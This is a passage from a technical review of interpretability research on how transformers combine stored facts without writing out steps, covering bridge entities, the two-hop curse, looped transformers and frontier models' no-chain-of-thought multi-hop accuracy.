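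The trained network did this for more layers. In one four-hop example, the last token was "2", and in the second and third layers its largest attention weight was on the token two places back, which is where the path leads. Neither layer copied anything useful, because the letter reached that token only after the third layer. The answer position then copied it in the fourth. Someone who added up attention across layers would count all three layers, even though only the fourth delivered the answer.

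In the letter task, the last position holds "dc" after one round of Retrieval, so it has fetched the bridge, as in sequential lookup. But the token that started as "dc" now holds "c2". In the next round, the last position can get "c2" either from the token where it originally appeared or from the one that started as "dc". If it reads from the one that started as "dc", the answer position appears in the attention map to be reading the intermediate fact again, but it is picking up the answer.

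The two main operations also differ in what determines their attention weights. Index depends on position, so its pattern stays in place when other tokens are swapped, whereas Retrieval depends on content and its pattern follows the matching token. Urrutia and colleagues measured this difference by swapping tokens. The same test could help with the box prompt, where a head that matches names should follow "Ann", but a head that always reads the first colour should not. The test cannot identify a shortcut by itself, because Index is the correct method for the number task.

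Urrutia and colleagues based this account mainly on attention patterns and information flow on questions the networks answered correctly. They also proved that a single attention layer can carry out Index or Retrieval, and found that keys and queries in the number network were arranged much as their construction predicts. The three operations are an idealisation, since the networks sometimes took more than one hop per layer. With only one trained network per task, it is unclear how often another training run would learn the same thing.

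In the number task, Wu and colleagues' programs, and Sanford and colleagues' task, the answer moves backward along the chain, from the fact that contains it towards the question. These studies are good evidence that transformers learn to combine facts before the answer position reads them, but the answer position skips the fact that contains the answer. They do not show a network learning the double induction head, in which the answer position instead skips "Ann has box 3".

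### Three ways to get the same printout

Suppose again that "Ann has box 3" comes first, and the printout shows the answer position attending to "red" but not to Ann's box. If the printout covers only the last layer, it cannot distinguish sequential lookup from the double induction head, because in both, the last "Ann" attends to "red" in the third layer. The query contains "3" in sequential lookup and "Ann" in the double induction head, but an attention map shows only the attention weights.

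The two mechanisms differ one layer earlier, where the last "Ann" attends to the "3" in "Ann 3" in sequential lookup, and "red" attends to it in the double induction head. To see this, a researcher has to print the attention pattern at "red" as well as at the answer position. Even then, attention from "red" to "Ann 3" shows only that "red" could have copied the name, because attention can be in the right place without moving anything useful, as in the number task.

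| What looks like a bypass | How the model gets to "red" | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| A single layer's map, viewed alone | The answer position read "Ann has box 3" in an earlier layer | The answer position's attention in all earlier layers |
| Composition at the fact tokens | "red" already holds "Ann" when the answer position reads it | Whether "red" attends to "Ann has box 3" in an earlier layer and copies the name |
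| A shortcut | The model uses a rule that ignores the box, such as choosing the first colour | Whether the answer stays "red" when Ann and Ben exchange boxes |

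## Where each step happens when the facts are stored in the weights

The facts needed to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" are stored in the weights and don't appear in the prompt, so the answer position has no intermediate fact to attend to, whatever mechanism the model uses. Every attention pattern for this prompt is therefore a bypass, and finding one doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut.

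If the model does use Lennon, the causal mask limits which tokens' hidden states can represent him. "Performer" comes before the song title and cannot attend to it, so the bridge has to form at "Imagine" or at the final "is". "Imagine" also comes after "spouse", so the model could go on to work out Yoko Ono at the same token. If the question is reworded as "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the bridge can form at "performer", before the model reaches "spouse".

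A large attention weight from "is" to "Imagine" therefore doesn't show whether the answer position is receiving the song title, Lennon or Yoko Ono. To find out, researchers have to read or change the state at "Imagine".

### The usual account

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, survey this research and describe a process in which models compute intermediate results layer by layer. For the "Imagine" question, it would work as follows:

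1. In the early layers, the state at "Imagine" picks up the word "performer" through attention, and the model adds what it knows about the song until the state encodes Lennon.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries Lennon to the final "is".
3. In the later layers, the model combines Lennon with "spouse" at that position and retrieves Yoko Ono.

This resembles the sequential lookup in Guo and colleagues' network, except that the model finds the bridge at another token and gets both facts from its weights.

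The clearest example is a small, eight-layer transformer that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* on invented facts and on two-hop questions made from some of them. Each question has three tokens: the source entity, the first relation and the second relation. Using the logit lens, they found that the bridge had a high probability at the first relation by layer 5. After that layer, the probability of the target rose at the second relation, the answer position.

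They then tested whether the later layers use the layer 5 state. They replaced it with a state for the same bridge entity taken from a different fact, much like replacing the Lennon state from "Imagine's performer" with the one from "Julian Lennon's father". Because the state at the second relation might already have contained the answer, they also replaced it with one from a question that had a different answer. Early in training, the network usually failed after these replacements, but its success rate later rose along with its accuracy on new two-hop questions. By contrast, replacing the bridge state with random noise hurt performance.

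This is good evidence that the network reads the bridge entity from that position and that any state representing the same entity will work. However, the network was trained directly on two-hop questions, and even so it failed on some questions when both facts were stored in its weights.

### Measuring the two hops separately

The first large study of pretrained models found weaker evidence. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One example is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

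For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They compared this with the same token's probability in a prompt about the singer of "Thriller". If the model recalls the bridge, the name should be more likely in the "Superstition" prompt. At the best layer, this was true for 71%, 72% and 78% of prompts in the three models, in order of size, compared with 50% expected by chance.

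For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that made the bridge's name more likely and checked whether the model's output became more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened for 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts, so the larger models did no better. The test compares the model's predictions for the two prompts, so it works even when the model is wrong about who the mother is.

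In the smallest model, both tests succeeded for up to 46% of prompts, compared with the 25% expected if each test succeeded half the time by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed about 45% of the time. The 46% is therefore little evidence that a model is more likely to use the bridge when it recalls it.

The results also varied widely by type of question, which the averages don't show. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both tests succeeded for more than 64% of prompts in 12 of the 52 types. One type with high success rates in all three models asks for the national anthem of a country identified by its president.

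Two-step reasoning over facts stored in the weights can be hard to learn. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models with 8 billion parameters still scored close to chance on two-hop questions about birth years after training on a trillion tokens.

### Which layers hold the bridge

Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge and the target at particular tokens and layers in six models. They began with 82,020 questions and tried to remove those that a model could answer without combining facts. For example, they dropped the "Imagine" question if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

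Biran and colleagues read the hidden states with a method called Patchscopes. It places a state from the original prompt into a second prompt, which lists several names with a short description of each. If the model then continues the text by describing John Lennon, they count the state as encoding him.

The table shows how often they found each entity and the average layer at which it first appeared. The first four result columns cover questions the models answered correctly, and the last covers questions a model got wrong even though both facts were stored in its weights.

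| Model (number of layers) | Bridge found at source token | Average first layer | Target found at answer position | Average first layer | First layer for bridge when the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 | 29.2 |
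| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 | 6.3 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared before the target on average, as the usual account predicts. The gap was only about four layers in the largest model, which has 80.

The layer at which an entity appears also depends on the tool used to detect it. In Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues found the strongest evidence for the bridge in the last layer using the logit lens, while Biran and colleagues found it around layer 9 using Patchscopes. A bridge that appeared only in the last layer would be useless, because no later layer could carry it to the answer position. Biran and colleagues explain that an early state can encode an entity before the logit lens ranks its name among the top tokens.

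But Patchscopes could also detect an entity too early. The second prompt passes the state through more layers, which might finish a lookup that the model had only begun. A description of Lennon would then show that the state contained enough information to identify him, but not that the model had already done so.

To check that information moves from "Imagine" to "is", Biran and colleagues blocked attention between the two tokens in seven neighbouring layers at a time. They also used two methods to look for the bridge at the answer position. In a large majority of cases, at least one of the three methods detected relevant information passing between the tokens, mostly in the middle layers. Blocking attention alone shows that the answer depends on something at "Imagine", which could be Lennon or Yoko Ono.

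The second lookup may leave little trace in the attention pattern. Biran and colleagues examined what attention and the MLPs each added at the answer position. In all six models, MLP updates ranked the final answer first more often than attention updates did. In Llama 2 13B, an MLP update did so for 68.5% of correctly answered questions, and an attention update for 28.8%. Once "Lennon" and "spouse" are both at the answer position, an MLP can turn them into "Yoko Ono" without the lookup appearing in any attention weight.

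### Failures with a late bridge or a strong one

Suppose the model identifies Lennon only in a late layer. The layers that remain may not hold the fact that he married Yoko Ono, even though earlier layers do. Biran and colleagues suggest this as a reason why models fail on two-hop questions when they know both facts, and they tested it with a method called back-patching:

1. Run the prompt and save the state at one token after a late layer.
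2. Run the same prompt again and insert the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there, so that the state goes through some of the layers a second time.

In the four Llama models, some choice of layers corrected 32% to 57% of wrong answers using the state at the source token, and 36% to 58% using the state at the answer position. The highest reported rate for any model is 66%.

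These figures show that many failed runs contained enough information to reach the answer, given more processing. They don't measure how much back-patching would raise accuracy, because a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and picking a successful pair requires knowing the answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs for each token.

The evidence that lateness caused the failures is mixed. In the table above, the bridge appeared later on failed questions in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B. Back-patching was also a little more successful at the answer position than at the source token in all four Llama models. Biran and colleagues take this to mean that the main problem may be at the answer position.

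Yu and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation, in which the bridge is too strong. Their method, logit flow, traces how individual neurons contribute to the score of each possible answer. As Pan and colleagues describe, logit flow separates even a one-hop question into four stages in different layers: entity subject enrichment, entity attribute extraction, relation subject enrichment and relation attribute extraction. For "Imagine's performer is", the first two stages build up and extract features of the song, and the other two combine those features with "performer" to produce "John Lennon".

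When a model fails a two-hop question, it often outputs the bridge instead of the target. Asked for Imagine's performer's spouse, it answers "John Lennon". Yu and colleagues found that in these cases the answer position draws heavily on the late-layer state at "performer". The model has already begun to combine Lennon with "spouse" by the time it uses the information from that state, so the information raises the score of "John Lennon" more than that of "Yoko Ono".

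They addressed this with back attention, which lets lower layers use higher-layer states from other positions, and multi-hop accuracy improved substantially. Like back-patching, this gives early layers results that the model normally computes too late for them to use. Accuracy would be expected to improve whether the model was originally finding the bridge entity too late or giving it more weight than the answer, so the improvement does not settle which explanation is right.

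### When the answer appears before the bridge

If models work through a chain one fact at a time, each entity should appear in a later layer than the one before it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this is not always true for longer chains. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, using two- to four-hop questions that the models answered correctly and for which they knew every individual fact.

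The table compares the average layer at which the first bridge appeared at the source token with the average layer at which the final answer appeared at the answer position.

| Hops | Llama 3 8B: first bridge | Llama 3 8B: answer | GPT-J-6B: first bridge | GPT-J-6B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On average, the answer to four-hop questions appeared before the first bridge in Llama 3 8B. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. GPT-J's averages do not show this reversal at four hops, but it answered only 42 such questions correctly. With three hops, the answer came before the second bridge in both models, though only slightly earlier in GPT-J. When Liu and colleagues counted individual questions, they found that inversion became more common as the number of hops increased.

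They explain this by extending an account of one-hop recall by Geva and colleagues. In their version, the MLPs in early layers recall many possibly relevant entities at several tokens at once. The wording near the end of a question can make its answer more likely before the model has identified every bridge. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the entity that fits. A step-by-step sequence would be the most likely path, but not the only one.

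An early answer could also be a guess. If a question ends by asking for a continent, "Europe" is a reasonable guess before the model has followed any of the chain. Liu and colleagues required the models to know each fact, but that requirement does not exclude questions that a model could answer from part of the wording.

To test whether the early signal matters, they added noise to the source entity's embedding, copied single states from this noisy run into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer states near the end of the question had a larger effect than those at the source token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect near the end was much weaker than at the source. The early answer therefore seems to have had little influence in Llama 3 8B, the model whose four-hop averages show the clearest inversion.

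Layer-order inversion is a serious problem for the claim that models always resolve long chains in order, but a smaller one for the account of the "Imagine" question. Liu and colleagues found no inversion between the source token and the answer position on two-hop questions, but they often found the target at the source token itself. In GPT-J, it appeared there at layer 3.8 on average, slightly before the bridge at 4.4. These unfiltered readings from early layers are noisy, but they are consistent with a model sometimes doing part of the second lookup before any information reaches the answer position.

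### Several answers in one vector

The state at "Imagine" could contain both Lennon and Yoko Ono if entity vectors already hold the answers to many questions. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of how this could work.

The vector for John Lennon could be a sum of parts, one for each relation: Yoko Ono for his spouse, Liverpool for his birthplace and musician for his occupation. This is called a superposition, because all the parts share one vector. When the prompt is about his spouse, the MLP would let that part through and suppress the others. Its weights would need to encode how to select a spouse, but not who married whom.

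Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 entities with up to 16 relations each. Networks that could adjust their entity vectors learned all the facts with 128 dimensions. Networks with fixed random vectors needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations, because their other weights had to store the facts.

The researchers then froze a trained network, invented a new set of facts, and calculated new entity vectors to represent them, without training the MLP on these facts. The network answered many of the new questions correctly, which is strong evidence that its MLP had learned a general method of selection. The experiment tested only one-hop questions.

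For longer chains, their main results are mathematical. With N entities and R relations, they prove that a transformer with k layers can answer k-hop questions without writing out the steps in either of two ways:

- **Look up each fact in turn.** The MLPs store the facts, and their width grows in proportion to N × R.
- **Store the answers in advance.** Each entity's vector contains the answers to every possible k-hop question about it, and its dimension grows in proportion to Rᵏ log N.

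In the usual account of two-hop reasoning, the model looks up each fact in turn. If the model instead stores the answers in advance, the vector for "Imagine" already contains Yoko Ono as the performer's spouse. The model would then narrow down the stored answers, first by "performer" and then by "spouse", without looking up Lennon separately.

The number of answers a model would have to store in advance grows quickly with the number of hops. With 16 relations, each entity has 256 two-hop answers and 65,536 four-hop answers. Stored answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for layer-order inversion, which becomes more common with more hops. But real facts are much more regular than random ones, so a pretrained model might need to store far less.

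Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer networks on questions with up to four hops. When the networks wrote out each intermediate entity, their answers were almost all correct. When they didn't, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations increased. This fits the theory, but both of the designs above use one layer per hop, so some of the drop may come from having too few layers instead of too little room in the vectors.

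### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Attribution graphs give more direct evidence for a bridge in pretrained models. An attribution graph breaks down the model's calculation for a single prompt into features, which are internal components that tend to respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. It estimates how much each feature affects the others and the output.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Dallas and then for Texas. The Texas features combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". In one test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. This is what we would expect if the model uses the state to look up the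 capital, and it is hard to explain if the model only stores a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

A graph can contain hundreds of features, and researchers usually group them by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini to group them, which let them test 100 questions like the Dallas one in Gemma-2-2B. The bridge was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. The method found a group of features for the bridge in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three and found bridge features in two that GPT-5 mini had failed to group.

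GPT-5 mini's input included the original prompt, so it might have labelled some features "Texas" because the prompt mentioned Dallas. To check whether the groups of features affected the answer, Patel and colleagues changed their strength. Turning off the bridge features lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling their strength raised it, both for questions Gemma had answered correctly and for those it had got wrong.

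On some of the failed questions, then, the model had found the right bridge but not used it strongly enough. In the failures that Yu and colleagues describe, strengthening the bridge could make errors more likely, because the model already tended to give the bridge as its answer. Two-hop questions may fail for different reasons in different models.

The 97 cases show that a bridge is usually present, but not where or when it forms, because the grouping method ignores each feature's token and layer. Changing the bridge's strength is also a less specific test than swapping it for another. Strengthening the Texas features might make "Austin" more likely only because it makes Texan words in general more likely, whereas getting "Sacramento" after swapping in California features requires the model to connect the new state with its capital.

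## Why knowing both facts is not enough

When a model writes out "John Lennon" before it answers, the name goes back into the network as an ordinary input token. In latent reasoning, the second lookup has to start from an internal state instead. A model that knows both facts can still fail if that state has the wrong form or is computed too late for the layers that hold the second fact to use it.

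### Facts learned separately

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts so that no answer could come from pretraining. Each pair of facts links a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "Where was Russ's spouse born?"

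They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 chains, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts in training and were tested on the two-hop questions.

The four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they answered without writing out the steps, all four performed at chance. In the two models where the researchers could measure the probability of each answer, the correct city was no more likely than a city from another test question. This failure is known as the two-hop curse.

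Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models fail because they find the bridge only after the layers that hold the second fact, as Biran and colleagues suggested for facts from pretraining. They trained the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed. If layer order were the only problem and facts were spread evenly over the layers, accuracy should also have been near 50%, because about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance.

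Another experiment added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether a correct bridge at that layer would have helped.

Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions when both facts were in the prompt, even with ten distracting chains, and some when both facts had appeared in the same training document. The second result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because the answer, "Showing", comes after "Russ" in the training document, and the model could learn to connect them directly without the intermediate step, "Hay".

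The best evidence comes from tests that combine a new fact with one from pretraining. Llama 3 8B learned 17 sets of facts about fictional people, such as their favourite programming languages. It then answered two-hop questions, such as who created a person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the pretraining facts, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No training text connected these people to the creators of programming languages, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

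In all 17 sets, the fact from pretraining was the second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test a new second fact about a familiar bridge, so their result does not show that one pretrained fact is enough when it comes first.

They suggest that the problem is how the model represents the bridge entity, "Hay". From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns a state that makes it output "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to start from "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-hop question, the model has to use the output state as an input, but training on separate facts does nothing to make the two alike. This would explain why storing the facts in the right order was not enough.

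### When the second fact is the new one

The eight-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained shows what happens when each of the two facts is unfamiliar in two-hop questions. It learned 40,000 invented facts. The two-hop training questions drew on 95% of them, and the network met the other 5% only as separate facts. This gives four kinds of test question:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on new two-hop questions |
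|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | 100% |
| Learned only separately | Used in two-hop training | Over 80% |
| Used in two-hop training | Learned only separately | Near zero |
| Learned only separately | Learned only separately | Near zero |

The network eventually became able to use a first fact that it had learned only separately, but after 3.5 million training steps it still could not use a second fact learned that way. In the paper's terms, it fails when the second hop is out of distribution.

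To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used attention knockout in three neighbouring layers at a time. For one-hop questions, they stopped the relation token (such as "birthplace") from attending to the entity (such as "Hay"). Accuracy fell greatly when they did this in the lower layers but changed little when they did it in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first, where the bridge forms. This had little effect in the lower layers, but in layers 6 to 8 it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

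By layer 6, the network has found the answer to a one-hop question. The upper layers only have to turn it into an output, which they can do without reading the entity. On a two-hop question, these layers have to read the bridge and look up a fact about it. They learn to do this for facts that appear as the second hop in training, but not for facts that appear only in one-hop questions, which never require it. The network has stored Hay's birthplace, but in layers that run before the bridge is ready.

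Zhang and colleagues then trained layers 6 to 8 on the missing lookups by feeding internal states for an entity and a relation directly into layer 6 and training the network to output the right answer. They didn't show it any two-hop questions about these facts. Accuracy on the two failing kinds of question rose substantially, which is good evidence that the upper layers had lacked the lookup.

The same asymmetry may explain why Llama 3 8B could use a new fact about a person's favourite programming language. The second fact in that chain came from pretraining, which had probably trained the model to some extent to use it as a second step. In the chains about Russ and Hay, the second fact appeared only in fine-tuning.

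### Learning each fact twice

If the upper layers cannot use a fact stored in the lower ones, the network needs a second copy of it. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, looked for this copy by measuring how much room the facts take up. They used an earlier finding that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

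Suppose there are N people, each with R relations to other people. Identifying one person takes log₂ N bits. The table compares three ways to store the information needed to answer two-hop questions, using 1,000 people and 17 relations as an example. It leaves out smaller storage requirements, such as the space for names.

| What the model stores | Bits | In the example | Parameters at 2 bits each |
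|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | N × R × log₂ N | 170,000 | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice | 2 × N × R × log₂ N | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Each two-hop answer separately | N × R² × log₂ N | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 fictional people. When the models answered without writing out steps, the measurements best matched each fact being stored twice. Writing out steps lets a model use the same layers for both lookups, and the measurements were then closer to each fact being stored once.

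The models' mistakes also fit this account. A model could answer a new two-hop question only if other training questions had used the question's first fact as a first hop and its second fact as a second hop. The requirement was looser for Zhang and colleagues' network, which could eventually use a first fact it had learned only outside two-hop questions.

The capacity evidence is indirect. In this setup, models trained only on one-hop questions stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of 2, and the two-hop measurements followed curves instead of a straight line. Probes also failed to find the bridge, even in models whose capacity and mistakes both suggested two-step reasoning. Some of the smallest models never learned to combine facts and memorised two-hop answers one by one, although combining facts would have let them answer more questions.

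### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once before it answers. The result of the first pass can go back through the layers that store the facts, so one copy of each fact could be enough. Back-patching has a similar effect by moving a single state by hand, but a looped model learns to reuse its layers during training.

Zhang and colleagues replaced their eight separate layers with four layers that run twice. Accuracy rose from near zero to 97% on questions where the network had learned only the second fact separately, and to 84% on questions where it had learned both facts separately. An appendix gives 60% instead of 84%. Deeper looped models did better, so these two figures may come from models of different sizes. On Wikidata facts written in ordinary sentences, the looped models scored between 62% and 79% on the same two kinds of question.

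Looping also made the bridge state more like an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge state at layer 5, where the second pass begins, with the same entity's state at layer 1 when it appears in the input. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Between these two states, it was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one.

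*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) tests whether looped models use these states. It studies a model that runs its layers six times and answers questions of up to 13 hops from stored facts. Probes detected the bridges one after another, in the order of the chain. When the researchers replaced the part of a state that represents one entity with that of another, the later bridges and the final answer changed to match. When they instead swapped in a state for the same entity from a question that had reached it by a different relation, the model kept its original answer in over 99.5% of cases. The model therefore represents an entity in much the same way whichever relation led to it, as a second lookup requires.

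But looping does not always work. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a looped model on one-hop facts about two separate groups of entities, but on two-hop sentences about only one group. The model never scored above 1.2% on two-hop questions about the other group. The ratio of two-hop sentences to facts that could appear in them was two, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' data, and raising it to four did not help.

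### Passing the bridge on as a word

Zhang and Chen solved this with a family of looped models called Baton. Between the two passes, Baton turns the bridge back into a token embedding, the vector with which a word first enters the network. For the prompt "Ann's mother's birthplace is", it works as follows:

1. In the first pass, the model predicts how "Ann's mother is" would continue. Suppose the answer is Carol.
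2. It averages the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the model is confident, the result is almost exactly the embedding of "Carol".
3. In the second pass, the answer position reads this embedding and looks up Carol's birthplace as if her name were in the prompt.

When training rewarded only the final answer, two of the three Baton designs answered 98% to 100% of the questions about the second group. In one test, Zhang and Chen passed the internal state on unchanged instead of converting it to an embedding. The first pass still found the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions, but accuracy fell to 3% or less. The bridge was correct and arrived in time, so its form must have caused the failure.

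The researchers propose two further conditions. Both hops must use the same computation that answers one-hop questions, and the answer position must not be able to read a decoded copy of its own answer from the first pass. If it can, the model learns to copy answers to one-hop questions, and those questions stop training the lookup that the second pass needs. The third Baton design allows this copying, and its accuracy rose to about 85% and then declined. When the researchers blocked most of the copying, the design's final accuracy was higher in all four training runs.

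Language models learn to predict every token, not just answers, and this caused new problems. In one design, the position that should work out "Carol" also had to predict the next word, "birthplace", and the model never learned to answer questions about the second group. The best design works out the bridge in a separate state that doesn't have to predict a word. Its accuracy peaked at 78% on average but fell to 49% by the end of training, when six runs ranged from 14% to 86%.

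During this decline, the model still retained all the separate facts and usually found the right bridge. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the damage was in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen found that the decline continued even when they replaced the unpredictable next words with idealised probabilities. It disappeared when they also stopped training the model on the non-answer words of two-hop sentences. It is unknown why learning to predict those words harms the lookup.

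This is a reason to be cautious about looping as a remedy. Controlled studies of two-hop reasoning have usually trained models on answers alone, and a method that works in that setting may not keep working under ordinary language-model training. But Baton's decline was observed in small models with a single sentence template, so it may not carry over to large models.

### Training facts in the form the model reads

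Another approach keeps the architecture and changes how a model learns new facts. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested whether pretrained models could combine a newly learned first fact with a second fact they already knew. For example, a model learned that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then had to name the head of state of that person's country.

After ordinary fine-tuning, three models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions. Before fine-tuning, they had answered 51% to 54% of such questions about the original facts. To locate the problem, Shi examined the model's internal state at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [person]". In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the second lookup uses this state from the early to middle layers until layer 24 of 28. At layer 24, the state was still closer to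 the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions, even though the model could recall the new fact.

Shi then replaced this state with the one the original model produces for "This is about Japan". On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but fine-tuning had not given it the right input.

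The remedy, called LEGIBLE, builds this replacement into training. Let h be the model's state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, and let e be the original model's state at "Japan" in "This is about Japan". Both come from the layer where the second lookup finishes reading the bridge. Training adds the penalty

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

which is zero when the two states are the same. A similar penalty keeps other people's countries where they were. LEGIBLE needs no two-hop questions for training.

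With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 62% to 71% of the two-hop questions, more than with their original facts. On questions from Balesni and colleagues that combine a new fact with an old one, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%. The model scored 67% when the question named the bridge, so 49% is most of what it could have achieved.

When Shi changed only the target, pulling h towards the vector that makes the model output "Japan", accuracy was only 22% to 23%. This supports the idea that a bridge in output form does not work as an input. However, LEGIBLE assumes that the model already knows the bridge and can use the second fact. It does not address the original two-hop curse, where both facts are new, or supply the lookup missing from the upper layers of Zhang and colleagues' network.

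### How far current models have come

Frontier models have become much better at combining facts from pretraining. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. He chose question types where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The models had to answer immediately, although some prompts included filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300).

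| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the individual hops correctly. When the prompt listed the facts for every hop and repeated the problem, the same model got all the two- and three-hop questions right, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. It therefore combines facts much more easily when they are in the prompt. The Gemini figures are less certain, because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning and counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong.

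OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One group of prompts starts from a city, finds the inventor its airport is named after, counts the letters in the surname and asks for the element with that atomic number. The other prompts in the group describe the city less and less directly:

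| How the prompt identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" instead of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used hand-picked questions, and a right answer does not prove that the model went through every step. Still, Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as we would expect if it has to work out the city first.

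Broader tests also show a jump. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues, measures how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time without written steps. It estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and projected about seven minutes by 2028. On the same tests, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes, with much higher scores on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including multi-hop lookups.

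Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suggests that looping helps because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This fits the results from small looped models, but other explanations are possible. OpenAI limited how much Astra uses the loop, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms…* (2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the longest sequence of hidden computation in Astra is not substantially longer than in GPT-4. Looping could still help at a similar depth by letting the model use each stored fact more than once, but Astra may also simply be a more capable model. Separating these explanations would require comparing Astra with a version trained in the same way without the loop.

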